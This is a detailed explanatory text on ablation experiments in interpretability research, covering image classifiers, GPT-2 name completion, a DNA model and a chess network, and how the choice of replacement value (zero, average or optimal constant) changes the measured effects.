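Averaging dilutes anything that happens at a single location. Let z₁ to z₄₉ be a feature's activity at the 49 locations, and let c be the amount by which the score rises when the feature's average activity rises by 1. Then

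fall from removing the feature at location p = c × zₚ / 49

fall from removing it everywhere = c × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₄₉) / 49

The ratio of the second to the first is the feature's total activity divided by its activity at location p. Suppose a feature has an activity of 4 at one location, 2 at three others, and 0 elsewhere. Removing it everywhere does (4 + 6) / 4 = 2.5 times as much damage as removing it at its strongest location. ConvNeXt rescales the averages before it calculates the scores, so the formulas are approximate, but this should matter little for such small changes.

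The average fall of 0.098 is 14 times the average fall of 0.007. The features are therefore about as active in total as if each were at full strength in 14 of the 49 locations. This ratio measures how widely a feature is active in an image, and it would be the same if the feature had ten times the influence on the score.

| Main pattern | Strongest location | All locations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
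| Flap track fairings (casings under the wing) | 0.001 | 0.012 | 12 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 0.005 | 0.081 | 16 |
| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 12 |
| Landing gear struts and nearby parts, Dash 8 | 0.008 | 0.151 | 19 |
| Windows on business jets | 0.003 | 0.038 | 13 |
| Struts between biplane wings | 0.006 | 0.121 | 20 |
| Wing and engine areas, Boeing 747 | 0.010 | 0.237 | 24 |
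| Windows on airliners | 0.014 | 0.074 | 5 |

The ratios are rough, especially the first one, because the local falls are given to so few digits, but the two kinds of removal still rank the features differently. Removing the feature for airliner windows does the most damage of any feature at one location but only the fifth most everywhere, because its activity is concentrated in a few places.

Removing a feature everywhere is a joint ablation of the feature at 49 locations. Averaging adds the contributions from each location, so interactions between locations are close to zero, as are interactions between different features in this layer. No later attention heads or convolutional layers could compensate for a loss, so self-repair can't explain why the effects are small.

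Dilution is only part of the explanation. A classifier that used only the strongest location would lose about 0.3 (49 × 0.007) when the feature was removed there. That is still modest, which suggests that each feature is only one of many contributions at its location. Sharma likewise concludes that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over several features and locations.

### Why no answer changed

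None of the feature removals changed the network's answer. This is weak evidence about whether the features matter because, as in the digit classifier, accuracy changes only when a rival overtakes the right answer. Blurring one patch reduced the right family's lead over its closest rival by 0.623 on average but changed only 1.5% of the answers. Removing a feature everywhere reduced the lead by at most 0.352 on average, for the Boeing 747 feature.

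Removing a feature can also change the lead by a different amount than the right family's score. Removing the feature for airliner windows everywhere lowered the right family's score by 0.074 but its lead by only 0.016, so the closest rival's score must have fallen by about 0.058. This feature seems to support airliners in general and does little to distinguish between them. Removing the Boeing 747 feature lowered the right family's score by 0.237 and its lead by 0.352, so it also raised the rival's score by about 0.115.

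### What a blurred patch removes

Blurring a patch affects every feature, at any location, that depends on those pixels. The filters in ConvNeXt's last layers are 7 × 7, as large as the grid, so the features at each location can depend on much of the image.

Sharma also measured how blurring changed the selected feature's activity at its strongest location. Blurring the matching patch lowered this activity by 0.310, while blurring the 3 × 3 region around it lowered it by 1.578. Blurring a random 3 × 3 region lowered it by 0.286, almost as much as blurring the matching patch. Most of the visual evidence for the feature at that location therefore lies outside the matching patch.

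Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found more extreme cases in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A feature they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background, although spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image caused the activity. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and judged that about 14% of those in layer 22 were most active away from the part of the image that caused the activity. Blurring the patch where such a feature is most active tests the wrong pixels, but removing the feature there still tests its effect on later layers.

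The feature removals also give an upper limit on how much of the blurring effect can pass through a selected feature. Removing the feature everywhere causes a drop of 0.098, so a blur that suppressed it completely could cause only about that large a drop through it. This is a fifth of the effect of blurring one patch and 2% of the effect of blurring a 3 × 3 region, so the rest must come from other features.

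Blurring the larger region did 9.4 times as much damage as blurring the single patch, but the region also covers up to nine times the area. The damage per patch is about the same, at 0.50 compared with 0.478. Sharma takes the larger effect as a sign that the evidence extends beyond the selected patch, which is consistent with these figures. Testing whether the patches interact would require blurring each of the nine alone and comparing the sum of the falls with 4.503.

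The random regions could also be better matched to the target region. Each could be centered on any patch except the target. If the target is in the middle of the grid, half of the 48 possible random regions overlap the target region, which makes the control look more damaging than it should. Other random regions may contain mostly sky, which a blur hardly changes. A fairer control would blur another part of the aircraft that has similar detail and doesn't overlap the target region.

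### Random features that are probably inactive

The control for the feature removals has a more serious problem. Few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active at any given location, so a feature drawn at random from the 8,192 is probably inactive there, and removing an inactive feature has no effect.

Li reports that an average of 2.5% to 9% of features were active at each token in three sets of autoencoders for image networks (552 of 6,144, 223 of 6,144, and 76 of 3,072). Sharma doesn't give the number of active features for the aircraft autoencoder, but if the share were similar, removing a random feature at one location would do nothing in more than 90% of the tests. All eight averages for this control were 0.000, as one would expect whether or not the selected features are special.

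Removing a random feature everywhere is a slightly better control, because the feature may be active at one of the other 48 locations. But only the selected features were tested in the images where they were strongest, so this kind of comparison mainly distinguishes active features from inactive ones.

The same problem arises when groups of features are removed. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing the 50 features with the largest weights in an action classifier lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features left it at 19.2%. Many of the random features were probably inactive or had small weights, so the comparison doesn't show that the top 50 matter more than other active features.

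One way to strengthen the control is to subtract something of the same size. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) removed features related to artistic style from an image-and-text model and compared each effect with the effects of 10 random directions of equal magnitude. This ensures that the control changes the activations, but a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given direction, so it will rarely have much effect on a particular score.

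Removing other active features as controls is a harder test. In the aircraft network, an experimenter could remove features that contribute about as much at the tested location as the selected feature does. If the selected feature is removed everywhere, the controls should match its total contribution over all 49 locations.

Testing every active feature and seeing where the selected one ranks would be even more informative. This would take little compute in the aircraft network, because only the averaging and the final scores have to be recalculated.

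### Patches in vision transformers

Dilution depends on how a network uses the information at each location. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and treats each one as a token, and its attention heads can move information between them. A classifier often bases its prediction on one extra token that collects information about the whole image, and attention can give a few patches much more weight than the rest. A model that labels each part of the image can instead use each patch's token separately.

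Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of output in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They subtracted only the change in the chosen feature from the original activations, so the autoencoder's error never entered the network. Sharma's method subtracts the same amount, but from rebuilt activations.

Their first experiments used a classifier of 200 bird species that reads the extra token in CLIP. When they suppressed a feature for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed its answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

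These results look much stronger than those for aircraft, where no answer changed. But Stevens and colleagues chose the birds as illustrations and don't report how often suppression changes an answer or what suppressing comparable random features does. The wrong answers were also closely related species that differ in the suppressed color, so the correct species may originally have had only a small lead in score. Measuring the scores would help show whether the answers changed because suppression had a larger effect or because the lead was smaller.

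In the second set of experiments, a simple classifier labeled each patch of an image separately. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a feature for sand at all patches of a beach scene in the image network DINOv2. Patches previously labeled sand became "earth, ground" or "water", while the other labels hardly changed. Because this classifier doesn't average over patches, removing the feature at a patch has its full effect on that patch's label. If removing a feature lowers one patch's score for sand by 5, averaging over 49 patches would reduce that effect to about 0.1.

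Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged patches as evidence that the features can be controlled independently. But if the sand feature was inactive on those patches, there was nothing to subtract from them, and their labels could have changed only through attention in the one remaining layer. As with the random aircraft features, there may have been no effect only because the feature was absent. A stricter test would suppress the sand feature on patches where it and other features are both active, and check whether the model still recognizes what those other features represent. Suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van, so the features don't always correspond to a single label.

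### From one feature to a whole region

Removing one feature at one location is a much smaller intervention than blurring all the pixels there. Several experiments from 2026 tested interventions between these extremes.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed a feature only on the smallest set of patches that held at least 80% of its activity, with a minimum of four patches. If a feature's values are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first three patches hold 90% of the total, and the minimum adds a fourth. This rule would produce most of the effect of removing an aircraft feature everywhere, while leaving locations where the feature is weak unchanged.

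The researchers also changed groups of features together on selected patches to increase or decrease a feature of the extra token. Changing groups of 32 or more patch features affected the target feature more selectively than changing smaller groups did. This is steering, so it doesn't show that the network normally relies on those groups.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) removed much larger groups of features from CLIP's patches. They shifted the crop of an image by one patch and checked whether each feature stayed on the same content. They called features that did "local" and those that moved unpredictably "global". The smallest model had 17,329 local features and 7,247 global ones.

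| Model and task | Intact | Without local features | Without global features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, classification accuracy | 74.8% | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| Smallest model, labeling parts of a scene | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| High-resolution model, classification accuracy | 80.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| High-resolution model, labeling parts of a scene | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |

The scene scores measure overlap with the correct labels, from 0 to 100. Local features matter most when each patch needs its own label. In the high-resolution model, removing either group doesn't lower classification accuracy. However, Ro and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so the results show what information remained available. A classifier trained on the intact features might still have relied on the removed ones. The researchers also didn't remove random groups of the same sizes.

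Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, connected changes to the image with changes inside the network. In one set of tests, the pictures showed birds on land or water, and the background was a misleading cue. Wang and Lu ran a classifier on the original picture and on a copy with the cue removed. They then reran the original, but replaced all the activations in the cue's region at one layer with those from the copy. Their measure is

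W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score for the copy)

Suppose the original image's score is 10 and the score of the copy without the cue is 6. If the replacement lowers the score from 10 to 7, W is 3/4, so changing that region reproduces three quarters of the effect of removing the cue from the image.

W was high in the earlier layers and fell in the later ones, after information about the cue had spread to other locations. Wang and Lu call the late stage "evidence lock-in". Some of this decline follows from the network's design. If a vision transformer's classifier reads only the extra token, replacing patches after the last layer can't change the answer, so W must be zero there for any cue.

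An experimenter could use the same method to explain the gap between 0.007 and 0.478 in the aircraft network. They would blur the matching patch, record all 768 values at the corresponding location, and insert them into the run on the original image. If the score fell by nearly 0.478, the blur would act mainly through the other features at that location. If it fell by much less, most of the effect would come from the other 48 locations.

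## Removing a unit at one token or one chess square

The aircraft classifier averages over 49 locations, so no single location can change its answer much. A language model predicts the next word from its last position alone, so removing a unit there can do far more damage than removing it elsewhere. Other positions can also be critical. In a DNA model, removing one row of weights at only the first position did 99% as much damage as removing it everywhere. In a chess network, overwriting what the network had stored for one square typically did enough damage to cut the chance of the right move from 50% to 13%. But the same removal may do nothing a few layers later, once attention heads have copied the information to another position.

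### Why position matters

A transformer applies the same weights to the running list at every position, so each unit has one output per position. Only attention heads bring in information from other positions.

To do this, a head computes three short lists of numbers at each position, known as the query, the key and the value. The query at one position determines which keys match it, and the value is what the head copies from the matching positions. Apart from a final multiplication by fixed weights, the head's output at position t is

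output(t) = w(t,1) × value(1) + w(t,2) × value(2) + …

The weight w(t,s) increases with how well the query at t matches the key at s, and the weights for each t add up to 1. In the sentence about Mary and John, a name mover at the last token might have a weight of 0.8 on "Mary", so removing its output at the last token takes away most of what it contributes to the answer. The same head also has an output at "store", but removing that output can affect the answer only if a later head carries information from "store" to the last token.

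Many automatic methods for finding circuits add up a connection's importance over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that result. A connection with an importance of +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of zero. A connection with 0.5 at each of 20 positions gets a total of 10, so it outranks one with 8 at a single position.

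Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, using gradient-based estimates of importance. Preventing scores from canceling across positions replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Ranking connections by their largest score at any position, instead of by the sum, replaced 17.5%. Changing only the sample of sentences replaced less than 4%. On the Greater-Than task, circuits that specified positions had far fewer connections than ordinary circuits and reproduced the model's behavior about as well.

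The last position usually matters most. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports similar estimates for five language models on prompts with a repeated passage. In these models, 64% to 74% of the total importance was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

### Two tests at the last token

Two studies from 2026 removed sparse features at the last token and got very different results. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on the name-completion task with 16 names, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the layer 9 residual stream at the last token. For every name, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name.

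Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average in sentences where its own name was the answer. It had almost no effect on other sentences. Munigety then removed growing groups of features and tested them on sentences with all the names:

| Features removed | Average logit difference | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
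| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, because the network has redundant pathways. However, the results are also consistent with features that work separately. Each of the top ten features serves a different name, so at most one of them supports the right answer in any one sentence. In another test, he reports how much removing each feature lowers the logit difference on sentences where its name is the answer, and these ten drops add up to 6.51. If each of the 16 names is the answer equally often, removing all ten features should lower the average logit difference by 6.51 / 16 = 0.41, which is close to the measured drop of 0.39.

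The share of right answers is also weak evidence about redundancy. Removing the relevant feature typically reduces the right answer's lead from about 3.7 to about 3.0, which is still large enough to keep the answer right. A joint ablation could test for redundancy only if it removed several features that support the same name.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks in which the prompt shows the model what to do. In one, called Word Content, the prompt pairs groups of words with arbitrary labels, and the model has to give the label for a group hidden among other words. For each task, they selected every feature that was active at the last token in at least 90% of all examples and passed a similar test within most groups of related prompts. They then removed all these features at that token, about halfway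 through the network.

The next table gives the results for a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Hoang and colleagues kept only the test examples that the intact model answered correctly.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with control features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
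| Applying rules with invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The controls were 20 sets of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active. These are much better controls than the random features in the aircraft network, most of which were probably inactive. But the match can only be approximate, because every feature that passed the 90% tests was selected and the controls had to come from features that failed at least one of them.

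### Why the results differ

How the researchers selected features explains much of the gap. Removing nine features that are active on nearly every prompt changes nine things in each example, while removing fifteen features that mostly serve different names changes about one relevant thing in each sentence. The number of features removed is therefore a poor guide to the size of the intervention.

The studies also count right answers differently. Munigety counts an answer as right if the correct name scores higher than the other name. Hoang and colleagues require the correct token to be the model's top prediction in its whole vocabulary. Suppose a feature indicates that a label should come next by raising every label's score by 5. Removing it doesn't change which label scores highest, but an ordinary word such as "the" might now score higher than all of them. The answer would then be wrong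 by Hoang and colleagues' standard, although the correct label still scored higher than the other labels.

The effect of removing features also depends on the task, even when the selection rule and the measure stay the same. Across four tasks and three kinds of autoencoder, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 points. The kind of autoencoder made a large difference on Word Content. Removing 25 features of a ReLU autoencoder, which has no fixed limit on active features, left accuracy on that task at 76.5%.

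The task may matter because the features play different roles. Munigety's features represent the answer, and after the ablation, heads in layers 10 and 11 can still fetch the right name from its own position. The features that Hoang and colleagues removed may instead help later heads find the answer by shaping their queries at the last token. If so, the answer would still be present earlier in the prompt, but the model would fail to retrieve it. Hoang and colleagues didn't test this.

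Even the wording of a sentence can change the result. Munigety rewrote the sentences in the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The features were nearly as active as before, but the average damage from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. (The 0.89 comes from a separate test with the original wording, so it differs from the earlier 0.67.)

Neither study shows whether one feature can compensate for the removal of another. Hoang and colleagues don't report the damage from removing each feature alone, and they note that the joint result doesn't show that every feature is necessary.

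### Restoring a unit at one position

Tzanakakis and colleagues, who found the strongly interacting pair of rows in DNABERT-2, also tested where a single row matters. They used GENERator, a model that reads DNA from left to right and predicts what comes next. They removed row 2371 of the MLP in layer 4 at some positions and kept it at others:

| Where the row was removed | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
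| Nowhere | 6.385 | 0 |
| Everywhere | 8.754 | 2.369 |
| Only at the first position | 8.722 | 2.337 |
| Everywhere except the first position | 6.386 | 0.001 |
| Everywhere, then restored at one comparable later position | 8.754 | 2.369 |

They summarize the benefit of keeping or restoring the row with

rescue = (loss when removed everywhere − loss after restoring) / (loss when removed everywhere − intact loss)

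For the first position, this is (8.754 − 6.386) / (8.754 − 6.385) = 0.9996, so keeping the row at that one position prevents almost all the damage. For the later position, it is zero.

Tzanakakis and colleagues also removed the row everywhere and then put back its normal output at the first position, which again gave a loss of 6.386. This doesn't add independent evidence, because the row's output depends only on earlier calculations, which the ablation leaves unchanged. Putting the output back at the first position is therefore the same calculation as never removing it there.

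Removing a unit at one position tests whether its output there is needed when the unit is intact everywhere else. Restoring it at one position tests whether its output there is enough when the unit is missing everywhere else. Suppose that a unit has an output of 1 at each of two positions, a and b, and consider four ways in which the network could use them:

| Network's output | Damage from removing the unit at a | Damage with the unit kept only at a |
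|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |

Removing the unit at *a* does no damage in the first and last networks, so this test doesn't show whether position *a* is irrelevant or position *b* compensates for its loss. Keeping the unit only at *a* distinguishes these two cases. GENERator's results resemble those of the third network, with *a* as the first position and *b* as all the others. The interaction between them is only 2.369 − 2.337 − 0.001 = +0.031.

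A second measure gave a similar but less consistent result. When the intact model generated DNA, 42.0% of the letters were G or C. Removing the row everywhere lowered this to 30.7%, and restoring it at the first position raised it to 41.2%. But removing the row only at the first position lowered the share to 29.2%, a bigger drop than removing it everywhere caused. The test covered only one row in one model, so it doesn't show that other strong rows depend on the first position.

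The first position held the same start-of-sequence marker in every test of the loss. No position in this model can receive information from later ones, so the row's output at the first position is a constant that carries no information about the DNA. Replacing that constant with its average would do no damage, but later layers appear to depend on its presence. On average, heads directed 37.9% of their attention to the first position, about 33 times an even share. The row may help cause this, but Tzanakakis and colleagues didn't test that by changing the attention.

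### Future moves in a chess network

In chess, the experimenters could predict which squares should matter. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's search through possible continuations. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and information can move between squares in any direction. A move's score depends only on the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

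If the network considers future moves, information about them might be stored on the squares where the pieces would land. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate from h4. The landing square of the third move is h4, although no piece has gone there yet. (A move here means a move by one player.)

From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network didn't. They then made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that made the original best move bad according to Leela but hardly affected the smaller network. They wanted to avoid changes that a simple rule of thumb would detect. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced everything stored for one square at one layer with the values from the changed board.

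The effect of a replacement is the fall in the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, replacing the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The control was the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 squares, leaving out the landing squares of the first and third moves and the square that had been changed. It averaged 0.55. This comparison is strict, because the largest of 61 effects will be high partly by chance.

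The important square changed from layer to layer. In early layers, it was the square that differed between the two boards. In middle layers, it was the square where the third move landed, and in late layers, the square where the first move landed. Jenner and colleagues looked for a head that moves information between these two landing squares and found L12H12, in layer 12.

For each puzzle, this head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together generally had a much smaller effect. The one weight clearly matters in some puzzles, but the network must often have other ways to use the information.

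A square could also matter because the network has learned that it is a good place for a rook, without computing what the rook could do from there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues identified heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they blocked information from leaving the square where the piece lands, except to the square the piece came from. This should hide what the piece could do after moving. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. Together with the replacement results, this is good evidence that the network uses some consequences of future moves.

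The evidence is strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. When the two squares differed, the effects were weaker, and removing the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 did more damage than removing the single weight.

### Later chess experiments

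Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which landing squares coincide and extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's landing square mattered in most types of five-move puzzle, but the size of the effect varied greatly. L12H12 was the most important head in three-move puzzles where only the first two landing squares coincided, and mattered less in the others. Averaging over all puzzles would hide these differences.

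Cruz also examined 609 positions in which the network gave roughly equal probability to two good lines of play. Replacing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network processes both lines and that damage to one favors the other. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

The network can also use look-ahead and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities and found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output didn't. Removing the one weight in L12H12 still lowered the log odds of the right move in these puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights. In cases where replacement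 had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, removing the weight displaced that move from first place 29.9% of the time.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the wrong final choices to a preference for safe play in late layers. The network solved 71.7% of the puzzles when steered against this preference. So damage from an ablation shows that the look-ahead information supports the right move, but other information can outweigh it.

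A newer Leela network shows a similar movement of information between squares. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, removed sparse features and measured the effects on move probabilities and later features. The features that mattered for a move became increasingly concentrated on its starting and ending squares, which the network uses to score the move.

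### When the information has already moved

The most common mistake in interpreting these experiments is to conclude that a location is unimportant after testing only the last layers. In the chess network, replacing the landing square of the third move does a lot of damage at layer 10 but little in the last layers, because by then the network has copied the information it needs to another square.

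Suppose that position p contains a fact, a head in layer 6 copies it to position q, and the network reads its answer from q. Removing the fact has these effects:

| Position | Removed before layer 6 | Removed after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| p | Damage | No damage |
| q | No damage | Damage |

A test can therefore come too late at p or too early at q. Munigety found that GPT-2 small uses both positions. He ran the model on sentences with changed names and restored the original running list at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it at the right name's position helped in every layer, while the last token became the main site only by layers 10 and 11. His feature ablations were in layer 9, before this shift, which may be one reason they did so little damage.

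If later heads can use the fact from either p or q, removing it at only one position does no damage, even after the copying. Either copy can substitute for the other, as one unit can for another, so the experimenter has to remove the fact at both positions in the same run.

Ablating a single head at p also leaves in place whatever earlier units have added to the running list there. Jenner and colleagues replaced the whole list for a square, so they could tell that something on it mattered, but not which unit had added it.

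Testing every position at every layer helps show when information moves, and removing a single attention weight tests one route it could take. Restoring a unit doesn't by itself identify the route. For example, GENERator's row acts at the first position, but the loss also measures predictions at later positions, so attention heads must carry the row's effect there. The result shows where the row's output is needed, but not which heads carry its effect.

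It is unclear whether the network uses information about the opponent's reply in the chess puzzles. Cruz could partly predict the reply's landing square from the network's activations, but replacing the activations on that square had little effect when it differed from the landing squares of the player's own moves. The network may not use the information, or it may store it on several squares, so that replacing one leaves enough on the others. Replacing the activations on several squares together would help distinguish these possibilities.

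## When zero and the average give different answers

A small experiment from 2026 shows how much an ablation's result can depend on the value that replaces a unit's output. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word appears for the second time. To find out which attention head drives this feature, the researcher removed heads from the same layer one at a time, using 2,000 sequences that each contained a repeat. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing it with its average raised the activity by 7%.

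| Head removed | Change with zero | Change with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

When the researcher removed head 6, a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% with either replacement value. The link between this feature and head 6 therefore doesn't depend on that value, unlike the link between the first feature and head 3.

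### What each replacement removes

A unit's output on input x is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is its deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that replacing the output with its average removes only δ(x), while replacing it with zero also removes μ. Any difference between the two results comes from removing μ.

Later layers may depend on a constant even though it carries no information about the current input. Suppose a unit's output is always between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and a later neuron subtracts 10 from it. If we replace the output with its average, the later neuron computes 0, which is a normal value. Replacing it with zero gives −10, which never occurs in the intact network, so training hasn't shaped how the following layers respond. Zeroing the unit would do the same damage if its output were always exactly 10 and therefore carried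 no information.

This may be what happened with head 3, but the result with the average doesn't prove that the head is irrelevant. The researcher calculated the average over the test sequences, all of which contained a repeat. If head 3 signals a repeat in much the same way each time, replacing its output with the average leaves some of that signal in place. Using an average over sequences without repeats would remove it. Wang and colleagues took this precaution in the name-completion task.

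The average isn't always the more natural value either. Most sparse features are at exactly zero on most inputs, so zero is normal for them and the average is not. A neuron that is −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half has an average of zero, which it never takes. In 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, showed an example of a neuron with two such peaks and proposed using a neuron's most common value instead. They removed a random half of the neurons in the attention heads of four models and measured accuracy:

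| Model | Intact | Most common value | Average | Zero | Value from a random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 55% | 45% | 42% | 42% | 26–30% |
| Mistral 7B (text) | 60% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 18–27% |
| RoBERTa Large (text) | 73% | 53% | 51% | 49% | 16–25% |
| ViT Base (images) | 80% | 48% | 49% | 49% | 39% |

The first three replacements gave similar results because most of these neurons have values centered on zero. Values from random inputs did the most damage, probably in part because the inputs were unusual, such as strings of random characters or images of random pixels.

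Zeros and averages can also give similar results when the damage is large. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads together from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 40.6 with zeros and by 36.3 with averages. That difference is smaller than the variation between samples of problems. In contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* reports that replacing heads with averages often did little to distinguish groups of heads.

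### How the choice creates or hides an interaction

Suppose a network's output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the values of two units, both at 1. Setting either unit alone to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The damage is 0 for each unit alone and 1 for the pair, so the interaction is +1, as it would be if each unit backed up the other.

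Now suppose each unit's average is 0.5. Replacing one unit with its average leaves a sum of 1.5, and replacing both leaves a sum of 1. The output is 1 every time, so all three damages are 0 and there is no interaction. Both calculations are correct. The output is 1 whenever the two units sum to at least 1, and their averages sum to exactly 1.

Replacing units with their averages can also hide a backup when the experimenter tests a whole range of inputs. Suppose the output is max(a, b), and the two units are always equal, at 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so each is a perfect backup for the other. Damage is the average squared change in the output. Replacing either unit with zero does no damage, and replacing both does damage of 0.5, so the interaction is +0.5. Replacing one unit with its average raises the output from 0 to 0.5 when both units are 0, which does damage of 0.125.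 Replacing both with their averages does damage of 0.25, so the interaction is 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.

Interactions also tend to grow with the size of the change, so when a unit's average output is far from zero, replacing the output with zero often produces larger interactions than replacing it with the average. Repeating the DNABERT-2 test with the two rows' outputs set to their averages instead of zero would show how much of their interaction comes from losing a constant.

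### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson proposed choosing the constant that does the least damage. They argue that an ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing.

For example, suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs and relies on one unit to tell them apart. Without the unit's information, the best it can do is give each class a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then −ln(0.5) = 0.69, which measures the value of the missing information. If the experimenter instead inserts the unit's output from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer, and its infinite loss overstates that value.

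For a unit A, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(output with A set to a, intact output)

where L is usually the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input does less damage. A random replacement does the average of the damages that its possible values would do as constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. They find the constant by starting from the unit's average and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss. If the later layers are linear and L is the squared error, the average is already optimal.

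They tested the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, removing one at a time:

| Replacement | Mean damage | Damage with the optimal constant, as a share of this (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Output on another random sentence | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Average | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Output on the same sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

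Most of the damage from zeroing a typical unit therefore disappears when a better constant replaces zero. For a typical unit, using the optimal constant does about as much damage as using the value from the sentence with other names, but the mean damages differ by a factor of eight. A few units for which the constant makes a much larger difference must account for this gap.

The choice of replacement values also affects how well a circuit appears to perform. Li and Janson compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with circuits from an automatic search, replacing the values of everything outside each circuit. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one. With the other replacements, automatic circuits with fewer connections had about 85% less loss than the manual one. Much of the manual circuit's apparent weakness may therefore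 have come from misleading replacement values outside it.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation has limits. A unit that normally gives exact information may have no neutral value, so some spoofing can remain. A fitted constant may also help the network do the task in a way it normally doesn't, which would make the unit look less important than it is.

In a joint ablation, the experimenter also has to decide whether to refit the constants. In the max(a, b) example with two identical units, 0 is an optimal constant for either unit alone. Replacing both units with 0 gives a joint damage of 0.5 and an interaction of +0.5. Fitting the two constants together sets each to 0.5, which reduces the joint damage to 0.25 and the interaction to +0.25. Joint fitting gives the lowest joint damage but requires a separate fit for each pair. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest interaction, because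 an interaction is a difference between damages.

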